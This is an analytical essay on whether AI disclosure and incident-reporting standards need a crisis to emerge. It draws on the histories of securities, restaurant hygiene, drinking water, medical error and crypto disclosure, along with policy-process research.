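# Do AI Disclosure Rules Need a Crisis Before They Become Standard?

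## What a disclosure standard is, and what it would mean to need a crisis

A disclosure regime is the set of rules, formats and institutions under which organisations report facts about their products, conduct or failures. Listed companies publish accounts, food makers print nutrition panels, factories report the chemicals they release, and airlines report accidents. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) observed in *Targeting Transparency* that governments often choose disclosure when ordinary rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. AI developers also disclose, mainly through system cards, which describe a model, its tests and its limits. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the Biden administration more openness about their security testing and their systems' capabilities, and US senators suggested a "nutritional label" for AI. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay on those promises,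 Mary Graham warned that disclosure rules can take years or decades to make products safer.

Disclosure becomes standardized when most disclosers report the same items, defined the same way, in a comparable format. Publishing reports is not enough. Suppose that two AI developers, Alder and Birch, each issue a safety report on a new model. Alder reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, and Birch reports 85%. But Alder's staff tried each request once, in plain words, while Birch paid outside experts to spend a week looking for wordings that worked. Alder lists two incidents for the year and Birch lists forty, because Alder counts only events that harmed a customer and Birch counts every occasion on which a model exceeded its permissions. Birch looks worse on both numbers but may well have the safer model. A customer or regulator could not compare the two reports even if every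 line in both were true.

### Product documentation and incident reports

Alder and Birch each published a refusal rate and a list of incidents, which are different kinds of disclosure. The refusal rate is product documentation, which describes a product or an organisation as it stands, as company accounts, food labels and system cards do. The list of incidents is incident reporting, which describes something that went wrong. A company can plan its documentation around a release date or a financial year, but it can't schedule incidents, and it has to notice one, decide that it counts and admit to it before reporting it.

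Incident reports also serve two conflicting purposes, accountability and learning. The Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, distinguished them in *To Err Is Human* (2000), its study of medical mistakes. Accountability calls for compulsory reports of deaths and serious injuries, with public findings and possible penalties. Learning depends on candour about near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and people are more candid when a report cannot hurt them. The Institute therefore recommended a mandatory system and a separate one that was voluntary and confidential. According to Graham's *Information as Risk Regulation* (2001), similar rules already required American airlines to disclose serious safety incidents and encouraged them to share near misses in confidence. Much of the useful information is in the confidential reports.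 The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) estimated that near misses in health care could be 7 to 100 times more frequent than events that hurt a patient, yet found far fewer systems for reporting them.

Incident counts can also mislead because a rising count can mean that a reporting program has begun to work. Colorado's hospital reporting program received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later, while New York's received about 20,000 a year. Differences in hospital safety don't explain gaps that large. The Institute of Medicine attributed much of the discrepancy to under-reporting, which is worst when a program is new. Several states also told the Institute that the reports they received were too thin and too varied to use, and asked for a standard format. Such a format would let analysts combine reports and follow them over time, spare hospital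 chains from filling in a different form in each state, and give patients information they could understand.

### The stages of a disclosure regime

A disclosure regime that matures passes through five stages: voluntary and varied reporting, a mandate, a common format, outside checking, and use by readers. The order can vary, and many regimes stall partway.

Companies disclose some things that no law requires them to disclose. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a comparison of eighteen disclosure policies, lists liability law, competition and publicized crises among the reasons. But companies often volunteer less than an outsider needs to make a decision, and each company picks the measures it likes.

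A mandate is a legal duty to disclose, whether or not the law also specifies what form the disclosure must take. Lawmakers have to decide whom the mandate covers, and companies fight hard over that decision. The American rules on reporting toxic pollution at first left out power plants and mines. They also exempted firms that used less than 10,000 pounds, or produced less than 25,000 pounds, of listed chemicals in a year.

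A common format settles what companies measure, how often they report and where readers find the results. The same pollution rules only partly achieved this. Every factory reported in pounds, chemical by chemical, but each could choose its own estimation method and later change it. Some of the sudden drops in reported pollution came from new methods and not necessarily from cleaner factories. A common format can also arrive years after the duty to disclose. Congress passed the securities laws in 1933 and 1934, but uniform accounting took about forty more years.

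Outside checking gives companies a reason to report, and to report honestly. An American law requires employers to give notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, but it relies on workers to enforce it by suing. Congress's audit office estimated that in 2001 employers gave notice in only 36% of the cases the law covered, 717 out of 1,974.

Readers' use of the information is the easiest stage to forget. In 2002 the US government introduced a color-coded scale of terrorist threats that was simple, uniform and hard to miss. Fung and colleagues recount that when the level rose, millions of people had no idea what to do. The researchers therefore judge whether a disclosure regime improves by the scope of the information, its accuracy and how much people use it.

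Regimes that get through these stages look alike. Graham had drawn five common features from American financial disclosure, and Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, took them up:

- Disclosure is mandatory, so a company with bad news cannot simply stay silent.
- The information is standardized, so readers can compare one company with another.
- Reports name the company responsible, so buyers, investors and voters know whom to reward or avoid.
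- Reports come at regular intervals, so readers can see whether a company is getting better or worse.
- The main purpose is to reduce a risk, which sets these regimes apart from laws that open government files for the sake of openness.

The 2007 book has a different list, built around design choices, and adds an enforcement mechanism, which seems an improvement given what happened with layoff notices. Both lists fit product documentation better than incident reporting, because accidents don't happen on a regular schedule and a confidential system for near misses deliberately omits mandatory reporting and public naming. An AI incident scheme may lack those features because it is designed for learning, so their absence doesn't necessarily make it weak.

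### Why such rules should rarely pass

On a simple view of politics, few of these regimes should exist, because a disclosure rule puts its costs on a small group and spreads its benefits over a very large one. A food company has to analyse its products and reprint its packages, and it may lose customers, while each shopper gets a slightly better choice of cereal. The company has good reason to lobby, and usually a trade association to do it through, but hardly any shopper has reason to act. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Fung and colleagues quote, wrote of policies with this shape that "it may seem astonishing that regulation of this sort is ever passed." Those who must disclose can also appeal to values that other people share, such as protecting trade secrets and personal privacy.

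The debate over reporting medical mistakes is an example of this imbalance. The Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that medical mistakes killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, more than traffic accidents did, and it called for public reporting of serious errors. Large employers such as General Motors might have championed the proposal, since they paid for a great deal of medical care. But the associations of doctors and hospitals opposed any system that would report serious errors for each hospital, and the employers instead set up their own groups to press for changes in hospital practice. The proposal reached a stalemate within months, according to Fung and colleagues.

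A crisis can shift this balance. It weakens the disclosers for a while, gives scattered readers one thing to be angry about, and gives politicians a reason to act. The effect fades with the headlines, and the disclosers are still there when officials write the details.

Readers of disclosures can also organise to win a rule without a crisis. In the 1960s and 1970s, community groups documented how banks were withdrawing from inner-city neighbourhoods, and in 1975 Congress made lenders disclose where they lent. The bill passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45 and the House by 177 to 147, despite opposition from the banking industry. It followed years of campaigning over civil rights and housing, with no sudden disaster. Some of the companies that have to disclose can also gain from a rule. Birch, which has tougher tests, might welcome a rule that forced Alder to test in the same way. But Fung and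 colleagues found that companies generally see such advantages only once a regime exists or looks inevitable, which makes them better at improving a standard than at starting one. Much of the case for needing a crisis rests on that finding, because something else has to get the regime started.

### What counts as a crisis

A crisis is a sudden, public event of harm or scandal that draws political attention to a risk. The definition has to be fairly strict, because if "crisis" meant any trouble that came before a reform, every reform would follow a crisis and there would be nothing to investigate. Scholars often leave the term undefined. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026), in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, reviewed 86 studies and found an explicit definition of crisis in only 35.5% of the cases those studies covered.

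The political scientist Thomas Birkland's concept of a "potential focusing event" lets a researcher identify a crisis without knowing whether any law followed. As *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes it, such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects an identifiable place or group, and reaches policymakers and the public at almost the same time. By this test, the estimate of deaths from medical mistakes was not a crisis, however shocking the number, and neither were the scientific reports of 1988 and 1989 on dietary fat that preceded American nutrition labels. Policy scholars call this kind of evidence an indicator. The boundary is blurry, though, because DeLeo and colleagues point out that indicators that accumulate quickly, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, can draw attention much as a sudden disaster does.

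Crises also come in degrees. The most severe involve mass harm. In 1993 a microbe in Milwaukee's water supply sickened more than 400,000 people and killed more than 50; three years later Congress ordered water systems to send customers annual reports on contaminants. Scandals reveal misconduct and may cause far more outrage than physical injury. Senate hearings on corruption in American labor unions, for example, led to a financial disclosure law in 1959. A near miss is the mildest degree, and it counts as a crisis only if the public hears of it and politicians take notice. Early in 2001, incidents in which genetically modified grain approved only for animals ended up in human food increased the pressure for labels in the United States, as Graham noted. That case sits near the mild end, since people were alarmed by a failure of controls and what it might lead to.

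The mildest degree matters for AI because, if a public near miss is enough to produce a standard, "needing a crisis" does not mean waiting for people to die. But the confidentiality that helps an industry learn from its near misses also keeps them out of the news.

### Three claims inside one question

Saying that disclosure rules need a crisis could mean that a crisis is necessary, that it is sufficient, or only that it speeds things up. Each claim can be true of mandating disclosure but false of making it standard. The union scandal led to a mandate, but the regime then languished for most of the next forty years.

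Saying that a crisis is necessary means that no disclosure regime became standard without one, so a single clear counterexample would refute the claim. The 1975 lending law counts against it, at least for mandatory disclosure.

If a crisis is sufficient, a standard should follow whenever one occurs. This looks doubtful. Many disasters fail to change the political agenda, according to DeLeo and colleagues, and school shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but do not often change policy. Testing sufficiency requires starting from disasters and checking whether rules followed, but histories of disclosure mostly start from existing laws and work backwards. Fung and colleagues can name a crisis behind the American rules on toxic pollution, drinking water and vehicle rollovers, but such a list leaves out the disasters that led to no new rules.

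The claim about speed is the most plausible and the hardest to test. It concerns the lag, meaning the time from a crisis to a mandate or from a mandate to standardization, and testing it requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence comes from proposals that were blocked for years and then passed soon after an event. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But regimes that lawmakers write in a crisis often begin as what Fung and colleagues call "half-baked compromises", with important parts missing. A crisis could thus bring the mandate forward and still leave the common format decades away. Economists have a similar idea, the "crisis hypothesis", which holds that economic crises induce reform. Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, rank it among the most widely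 accepted ideas in their field, but add that nobody yet fully understands how it works.

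## How a crisis produces disclosure law, and how often it does

Economists have no agreed explanation of why crises bring reform, but political scientists have a widely used one. John Kingdon, who interviewed officials in Washington in the late 1970s about health and transport policy, described three mostly separate processes. Officials and journalists notice problems, specialists work out solutions, often years before anyone wants them, and elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians can safely support. A law becomes possible when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. A change of government can open one, and so can a focusing event of the kind Birkland studied.

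### From event to law

In Los Angeles, a disclosure rule took effect two months after a scandal. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. The county already inspected restaurants aggressively, but they did not have to show customers the results. One month after the first broadcast, the county's board of supervisors voted to make restaurants post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the front window, and the rule took effect a month later. *Eighteen Major Cases*, the appendix to *Full Disclosure*, describes the origins of this rule and seventeen other disclosure policies.

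First, attention rose. In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Roberta Romano (2024), a law professor at Yale, explains why attention moves politicians. Legislators who want to keep their seats conclude that they must act, even though nobody can yet be sure what went wrong or what would fix it. Romano was writing about Congress and banking crises, but a county supervisor facing angry diners is in much the same position.

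The California Restaurant Association and many local associations opposed the grades, as one would expect from the usual politics of disclosure, but the supervisors voted for them unanimously.

The supervisors also had a template. County inspectors already started each restaurant at 100 and deducted points for vermin, unsafe food temperatures and other faults, so the new rule only had to turn the score into a letter and put it where customers would see it. Officials have also drawn on older formats after other crises. After a series of deadly crashes, Congress ordered rollover ratings for cars in 2000, and regulators borrowed the five-star scale they already used for front and side impacts. Washington State had a law on notifying residents about released sex offenders four years before the murder of a seven-year-old, Megan Kanka, led New Jersey to pass one.

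The drinking water reports that Congress ordered after the Milwaukee outbreak worked less well. The law did not require consistent testing protocols, units or layouts, so residents could not compare water systems. A 2003 review of reports from nineteen cities found that some buried or omitted the health effects of contamination and many made sweeping and inaccurate claims about safety. These few cases suggest that a crisis produces a common format quickly when somebody has already designed one, and otherwise may produce only a duty to report.

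Finally, Romano notes that once a law has passed, legislators and the public lose interest and leave technical matters to agencies. A disclosure's format is largely a technical matter, so officials often settle it when few people outside the industry are paying attention. Some evidence suggests that restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles became more lenient over time. That may explain part of the rise in A grades, from 58% of restaurants at the start to 83% by 2003. It probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because studies also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13% to 20%.

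### Crashes, scandals and the timing of rules

A single case that fits the theory does not show how common the pattern is. The longest records come from finance. Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* reviews 300 years of English and American markets and concludes that crashes cause new regulation. Every English securities regulation of the 18th century, and every proposal for one, came right after a sustained fall in prices. The first significant American law, in New York in 1792, followed a crash that year, and the federal laws of the 1930s followed the crash of 1929. The telegraph and the telephone transformed trading but did not lead to a comparable burst of new rules.

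Banner's explanation is mostly about the opponents of regulation. People had always suspected speculators of manipulating prices and wasting capital. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1791 that ships were lying idle while money went into gambling on stocks. But as long as prices rose, too many people were making money for such complaints to have much effect. When prices fell, many defenders of the market became critics. In securities, then, a crash can weaken the opposition and also turn some opponents of regulation into supporters. Banner calls this a general trend with exceptions, since some crashes led to no regulation and some regulation came without a crash.

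The trend may also be specific to securities law. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked American financial laws by importance, using citations much as a search engine uses links. The idea that Congress passes major laws only in crises fitted securities laws well but banking laws far less. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), which covers American laws from 1913 to 2020, treats crises as only one important type of unpredictable event that drives financial lawmaking. Both findings are compatible with Kingdon's account, in which a disaster is one of several things that can open a policy window.

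The largest count, by Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017) in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, covers scandals and rules in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They searched the archives of leading newspapers, such as the *Financial Times* in Britain and *La Stampa* in Italy, added cases from the academic literature, and asked local experts to check the results. An event counted as an accounting scandal if it involved financial reporting, broke the law or moral standards of the time, hurt outsiders such as shareholders, and caused a public outcry. Events that met every test except the first, such as bribery or insider trading, went into a wider class of corporate scandals. The rules included laws, accounting standards and written voluntary codes. Some of these rules concerned investor protection rather than disclosure.

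The search found 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 rules. The countries together averaged 4.2 scandals and 2.4 rules a year from 1800 to 1969, and 33.1 scandals and 14.7 rules a year from 1970 to 2015. Some of that increase must come from thinner archives and fewer countries in the early decades, but stock markets also grew enormously.

Because both series rose together, a simple correlation between them says little about which leads to the other. Hail and colleagues therefore tested which tends to come first. Without its finer details, their equation for rules is:

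Probability of a new rule this year = F(a + b × S + c × R + controls)

S is the share of the previous three years in which the country had at least one new scandal, and R is the share in which it adopted at least one new rule. F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The controls include income per person and inflation. If b is positive, past scandals help to predict new rules after controlling for past rules. Economists call this a Granger causality test, although it tests only whether one series helps to forecast another. A second equation predicts scandals in the same way.

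Scandals predicted new rules, but only weakly. A country with no scandal in the previous three years had a 16% chance of adopting a rule in a given year, compared with 22% for a country with a scandal in all three. Past rules were a better predictor, raising the chance of another rule from 15% to 31%. Regulators seem to spend much of their time extending and repairing existing rules.

The link between scandals and later rules is also fragile. It was not statistically significant for 1800–1945 or 1970–2015 alone, although the later period is hard to test because Britain had only six years without a scandal and Japan eight. When each country was tested separately, the link was significant in 14 of the 26. For accounting scandals and accounting rules, the data closest to disclosure, it appeared only in the simplest version of the equation. Adding a separate measure of financial crises, including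 stock market crashes, did not improve the predictions, which is some evidence against Banner's answer. But Banner counted major securities laws, while the larger study counted many lesser rules that a crash might not affect.

The more surprising result is that rules also came before scandals. Rules in each of the previous three years raised the chance of a scandal from 21% to 35%. Britain's Bubble Act, for example, dates from June 1720, and the South Sea Bubble burst that autumn. Hail and colleagues offer three explanations:

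- Regulators may fail to enforce a rule, or companies may move their misconduct to areas that the rule does not cover.
- An explicit rule may let regulators identify and punish conduct that used to pass as normal. After the United States banned the bribery of foreign officials in 1977, its securities regulator brought 8 cases in the first ten years and more than 50 in the first twenty.
- A rule may backfire. Germany's commercial code of 1861 made companies report assets at current market values, a practice that later contributed to a bubble and a crash in the early 1870s.

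The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The second is especially plausible for disclosure rules, because the required reports give journalists and investigators information that can expose a scandal. If it is right, a scandal soon after a new disclosure rule could mean that the rule is working, much as a rise in recorded hospital errors can mean that staff are reporting more of them.

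### The origins of eighteen disclosure policies

Most of those financial rules either went beyond creating a disclosure regime or fell short of it. The cases in *Eighteen Major Cases* are fewer but more relevant. Fung and colleagues did not sort them by origin, but their histories are detailed enough to do so. In the table below, "crisis" means that a sudden event or scandal directly prompted the policy, and "mixed" means that such events contributed alongside slower pressures, or that no single event stood out.

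| Origin | Number | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 9 | Company finances (the 1929 crash); toxic releases (the Bhopal disaster); sex offenders' addresses (the murder of Megan Kanka); drinking water (the Milwaukee outbreak); restaurant hygiene (the television footage); vehicle rollovers (the crashes of 2000); terrorist threats (the attacks of September 11, 2001); union finances (the Senate corruption hearings); infectious diseases (cholera and later SARS) |
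| No crisis | 5 | Workplace chemicals; nutrition labels; medical mistakes; mortgage lending; school performance |
| Mixed | 4 | Campaign contributions; plant closings; international accounting standards; genetically modified food |

In the mixed cases, it can be hard to say what caused the policy. Congress passed the modern American law on campaign contributions in 1971, before the Watergate scandal, and strengthened it in 1974 because of the scandal. European labels for genetically modified food followed protests against the food itself, but mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification, had already made consumers distrust official assurances. Some of the crisis cases are debatable too. Americans were losing confidence in tap water for reasons besides Milwaukee, and the Los Angeles scandal consisted of television footage, not an outbreak of food poisoning. Moving those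 two to the mixed group leaves seven crisis cases out of eighteen, while counting every mixed case as a crisis gives thirteen.

Even on the broadest count, a crisis was not necessary for a mandate. Disclosure became compulsory for workplace chemicals, nutrition labels, mortgage lending and school performance without one. The policies that began in a crisis also did not become more standardized as a group. Sex offender notification began in a crisis, and states carried it out in very different ways, while nutrition labels had uniform formats and serving sizes from the day they became compulsory in 1994. But school report cards, which also began without a crisis, varied widely from state to state.

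A crisis can also improve a disclosure regime that began without one, even when the crisis is about something else. The original mortgage disclosures of 1975 covered little more than where banks made loans. In 1989, while Congress was dealing with the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan associations, community groups persuaded it to make lenders also report the race, sex and income of borrowers and the applications they had turned down.

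### Crises that led to no standard

Half of the eighteen policies began with a crisis. We can't infer from this that a crisis has about an even chance of producing a disclosure rule, because Fung and colleagues selected policies to study, not crises. As an invented example, suppose that a researcher follows 100 risks for thirty years and records which of them cause a crisis and which end up with a disclosure standard.

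| | Standard | No standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| No crisis | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

In this example, a historian who looks only at the twelve standards, in the table's first column, finds that nine of them, or 75%, followed a crisis. Someone in the middle of a crisis needs the first row, where nine of sixty crises, or 15%, led to a standard. Without a crisis the chance was 3 in 40, or 7.5%, so a crisis doubles the chance of a standard but still usually fails to produce one. Nobody has filled in the whole table for disclosure, because nobody has a full list of the crises that led to no standard.

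In American banking, the gap between the two percentages is reversed. Romano took 25 banking laws from a federal agency's list of the most important ones. Ten of them, or 40%, were passed during a banking crisis or in the two years after it, which is more than chance would explain. All three modern banking crises, or 100%, produced laws, but economists usually identify a banking crisis partly by the government's intervention. A crisis that the government ignored might therefore never have been counted.

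The best-documented failure in disclosure concerns medical mistakes. The Institute of Medicine's 1999 estimate of the deaths they caused drew the kind of attention a disaster does, though it was not strictly a crisis. Within weeks, 51% of Americans in one poll had heard of the report. President Clinton endorsed its goal of halving medical errors in five years. The Institute proposed two reporting systems, one public and one confidential, which gave Congress a template.

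The estimate did not weaken the opposition. The deaths had occurred one at a time across the country, and no single hospital or executive was in disgrace. Health-care providers opposed public reports on each hospital. They also wanted to keep information about errors out of lawsuits, which trial lawyers opposed. In 2005 Congress passed a law for voluntary reporting with strong confidentiality, roughly the half of the proposal that hospitals could accept. *Eighteen Major Cases* records that 23 states were collecting data on errors by 2006, but nearly all of them kept it confidential. Minnesota, which had required public reports for each hospital since 2002, was an exception.

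Cryptocurrency had a crisis in November 2022, when the exchange FTX collapsed within days with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A template for a disclosure law existed here too. A Senate bill from that August would have put much of the crypto trade under a federal regulator and required trading platforms to make disclosures. But FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the bill's best-known supporters, and the scandal damaged the bill. Some exchanges began to publish statements of their reserves in differing formats, but over the next two and a half years Congress passed no law requiring exchanges to report in a common one.

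FTX is a less certain example than medical mistakes, because a late law is still possible and related rules did appear. In July 2025 Congress required issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency, to report on their reserves every month, but FTX's customers had lost money they deposited with an exchange. The European Union adopted disclosure rules for crypto companies in 2023, but negotiators had agreed on the main terms before FTX failed. In both the medical and the crypto case, attention rose and a proposal existed, but the hospitals kept their political strength and the crypto proposal lost its credibility when reformers most needed it.

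### Whether crisis laws are bad laws

A law passed after a crisis may still be a poor one. Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, criticized the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, on these grounds. The Act required companies to have independent audit committees, but none of the four studies then available had found that such committees improved a company's performance. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* extends the argument to crisis laws in general. Legislators feel they must act quickly, so they adopt ready-made ideas and leave agencies to work out the rest. The flaws persist because repeal is hard.

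Repeal is hard partly because opponents can block a bill at so many points in Congress. The regulated companies may also stop wanting repeal, because once large firms have paid to comply, the rules keep smaller rivals out. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, as saying that "burdensome regulation acts as a bit of a moat around our business."

Romano's later work supports part of this charge. Crisis laws on banking contained more regulation and were more complex than other banking laws, although one of the three crises had much less effect than the others. This doesn't show that crisis laws are worse, and Romano accepts that a complicated banking system may need complicated rules. The proposed remedy is to reassess such laws at regular intervals, when legislators know more and the panic has passed.

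In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replies that reformers cannot simply wait for a calmer moment. In his account, investors are a "latent group", numerous but scattered and badly organised, and in normal times the financial industry beats them. A crisis changes this for a while because ambitious politicians become willing to take on the work of organising them. Afterwards the industry regains its advantage. Officials hesitate over the details, enforcement softens and Congress starts to cut the law back. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He concedes that reform laws often contain flaws, but thinks that the industry usually gets those removed soon enough and that the greater danger is losing the useful parts too.

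After a crisis law passes, Romano expects its mistakes to last, while Coffee expects its protections to erode. Disclosure regimes have done both, and some have improved. The union finance rules kept much the same categories and definitions for forty years, even though few union members used the reports. The toxic release rules grew in the 1990s, but in 2006 the Bush administration tried to cut them back. Rollover disclosure improved. Regulators first estimated the risk of a rollover with a mathematical formula, but the law required them to develop a road test and consider the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, and by 2004 they had a more accurate test. That requirement, which Congress passed in the middle of a crisis, comes close to the reassessment Romano wants.

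Coffee's claim that reform needs a crisis is too strong for disclosure as a whole, given the four mandates that passed without one. But three of those four had organised supporters before Congress or the regulators acted. Unions campaigned for information on workplace chemicals, consumer groups and health charities for nutrition labels, and community groups for the lending data. Because the people who wanted the information were already organised, they had less need of a crisis to bring them together. Organisation may be the closest substitute for a crisis, but it didn't guarantee success, and the consumer groups that wanted public reports on hospital errors failed to get them.

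## Securities: a law four years after the crash, uniform accounting forty years later

Investors are the scattered, badly organised group that Coffee had in mind, so securities disclosure ought to depend on crises more than most kinds of disclosure do. The usual history supports this, since Congress passed disclosure laws in 1933 and 1934, after the American stock market crashed in October 1929. But Britain, most American states and the New York Stock Exchange already required much of the same information before the crash. And for decades after the laws passed, investors still could not safely compare one company's profits with another's.

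### Disclosure before the crash

The New York Stock Exchange began asking companies about their finances in 1869. It had no legal power over them, but it could refuse to list their shares. Hilke (1984), in *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations*, traces how the exchange used that threat. From 1900 it sought a separate disclosure agreement with each company. In 1910 it closed the department that handled unlisted shares, and most of the companies affected applied for a listing. Over the next decade most firms agreed to publish regular financial reports, although some of the largest and oldest held out. The exchange asked for more detail in 1926, separate depreciation figures in 1927 and outside audits in 1928. By the early 1930s a company applying for a listing had to supply 22 items of information.

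The exchange still had to negotiate with companies over disclosure. According to *The work of the Stock Exchange*, a handbook of the period, the exchange asked companies to publish their earnings every quarter whenever it could, and some refused. Seasonal businesses argued that one quarter's figures would mislead investors. Others said quarterly earnings were too easy to manipulate, for example through a bargain sale at a dry goods store.

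The economist George Benston later compiled figures on what listed companies disclosed before the 1934 law, and concluded that a voluntary system could be good enough. Sommer (1973), a commissioner of the federal securities regulator, used the same figures in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market* to argue the opposite. He pointed out that 38% of the companies on the exchange had not disclosed their sales and 54% had not disclosed their cost of goods sold. Without those two numbers, an investor can see a company's profit but not how the company made it. Still, 62% of listed companies were reporting their sales before any federal law required it.

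State laws covered companies that the exchange did not. Kansas passed a "blue sky" law in 1911, so called because it targeted promoters who would sell shares in nothing but blue sky, and several states copied it. Hilke's item-by-item comparison found that by January 1920 several states already required nearly everything that the federal Act of 1933 later would. Kansas and its imitators went further, requiring companies to reveal any inside information that might affect the value of the shares. A company could avoid these laws only by giving up buyers in the states that had them. But New York had no such law, and officials in other states complained that violators were hard to catch.

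Britain had a national disclosure law by 1900. Mahoney, in *Mandatory Disclosure as a Solution to Agency Problems*, traces it to decades of lawsuits over the "promoter problem". Suppose a promoter buys a factory for £10,000, sets up a company and chooses its directors, who buy the factory from him for £15,000 of the public's money. The directors should have bargained for the shareholders, but they owe their seats to the seller. Judges had begun to make promoters reveal such interests, and the Companies Act of 1900 turned the judges' demands into a list of required disclosures. A prospectus, the document that offers shares to the public, had to name anyone selling property to the company and state the price. It also had to set out commissions, payments to promoters, the directors' own interests, and important contracts from the previous three years. The draft bill had also required disclosure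 of every material fact that a director or promoter knew, but Parliament removed that duty.

The British Act was the most direct template for the American Securities Act of 1933. Mahoney shows that the 1933 Act borrowed heavily from it, and Sommer describes Congress as choosing a system similar to England's. The evidence that Congress copied the state laws is weaker, because a shared list of items does not prove borrowing. The overlap does show that many companies already had practice in supplying the information.

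### What Congress passed in 1933 and 1934

By 1932, shares listed in New York had lost 83% of their value. Congressional hearings revealed that companies had exaggerated their profits, insiders had traded on private information, and banks such as National City and J. P. Morgan had made secret deals. Congress still passed no general disclosure law until after Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933. The crash had put the problem on the agenda, but opening Kingdon's policy window also required an election.

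Congress had two ready solutions to choose from. Platt (2024), in *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure*, recounts that the Senate approved a proposal to let the federal government decide which companies deserved to sell securities, as some states already did. A rival bill, which the law professor James Landis helped draft, required companies only to disclose the facts and left the judgment to investors. Congress chose disclosure, the milder option. The securities industry fought the new law, but few of its critics opposed compulsory disclosure itself. Seligman found in *The Historical Need for a Mandatory Corporate Disclosure System* that nearly all of them objected instead that some provisions were so severe that they would stop companies from raising money.

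The Securities Act of 1933 covered new issues. Before selling securities to the public, a company had to file a registration statement with a federal agency, a duty that now falls on AI developers too when they sell shares. The statement had to describe:

- the business, its directors and anyone who held more than 10% of the shares
- the company's debts, and what it would do with the new money
- payments to promoters, underwriters and directors
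- the company's assets, liabilities, profits and losses

The statement took effect automatically after twenty days unless the agency brought formal proceedings over a material error or omission. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then required companies to file regular reports for as long as their shares were listed on an exchange. It also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to run the system.

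The laws did not cover banks, railroads, securities sold within a single state or, in the 1933 Act, stock that companies had already issued. Felix Frankfurter, Roosevelt's adviser on the 1933 bill, called it a "modest first installment". Fung and colleagues blame these gaps on opposition from business and the investment banks, but exempting the railroads also spared them a second set of reports. Hilke points out that since 1920 they had been filing public annual reports with their own regulator, on a form that covered 591 aspects of their operations and finances.

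The regime that companies met in the 1930s also differed from the one Congress had written. Platt argues that its real founder was Baldwin Bane, a now little-remembered mid-level official with little financial expertise and not much interest in the details of the statute. The Act gave the agency twenty days and a formal procedure for blocking a bad statement. Bane's staff instead read each statement and wrote to the company listing its deficiencies, and the statement took effect only after the company had made the changes. Platt finds no authority for this in the Act, but the letters made the disclosure duty workable. They let a small agency do far more than it could have done through formal proceedings, partly because they turned the companies' lawyers and accountants from adversaries into partners. They also moved much of the regulation out of public view.

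### Forty years without comparable accounts

Bane's letters could improve one company's filing at a time, but they did not make different companies measure profit in the same way. Suppose two companies each buy a machine for $10 million and each earn $3 million a year before allowing for wear. The first spreads the cost over five years, so it charges $2 million a year and reports a profit of $1 million. The second spreads it over twenty years, so it charges $500,000 and reports $2.5 million. Both companies are honest and equally successful, but the second looks two and a half times as profitable. Until 1963 companies did not have to tell investors which accounting policies they used, so even a careful reader could not correct for the difference.

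In 1934 Congress gave the SEC authority to issue uniform accounting standards, but the SEC deferred to the accounting profession, which left companies wide discretion. Homer Kripke, a law professor and authority on accounting, called setting uniform standards the Commission's most important task and wrote that it "sat on its own hands for 40 years." Romano's point about legislators leaving technical matters to agencies fits this case well, except that the SEC then left the matter to accountants, whose clients were the companies.

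A wave of mergers finally forced the move to uniform accounting. Between 1962 and 1969, 22% of the Fortune 500, the list of America's largest companies, disappeared through mergers. Conglomerates such as Gulf and Western and Ling-Temco-Vought could immediately raise their reported earnings by choosing accounting methods that left out part of a merger's cost. For example, if a conglomerate paid $100 million in shares for a business whose books showed assets of $20 million, one method let it record only the $20 million, so the other $80 million never counted against its profits. Mergers also reduced the information available to the public, because a business that had published its own accounts became one line in a larger company's.

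Conglomerate share prices then collapsed. The Federal Trade Commission called conglomerate accounting a tool of deception and urged the SEC to outlaw it. In 1968 Congress required bidders to disclose cash offers that would give them more than 10% of a company's stock, and two years later it cut the threshold to 5%. The SEC also made companies report separate figures for each line of business. The wider market fell next, with the Dow Jones average dropping 35% in 1969 and 1970, and investors began to stay away. To win them back, reformers replaced the Accounting Principles Board, through which accountants had regulated themselves, with the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which began work in 1973. The FASB was also private, but it had broader representation, a larger professional staff and the authority to make companies follow its standards.

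Uniform accounting thus needed a second crisis, four decades after the crash that produced the mandate. This crisis was much milder, with a fall of 35% compared with 83% in the first, but reformers now had help that those in 1933 had lacked. By 1970 large institutional investors and professional analysts were reading company accounts for a living, and they understood the technical questions well enough to press for answers. Their support and that of the regulators outweighed opposition from the conglomerates and some large accounting firms.

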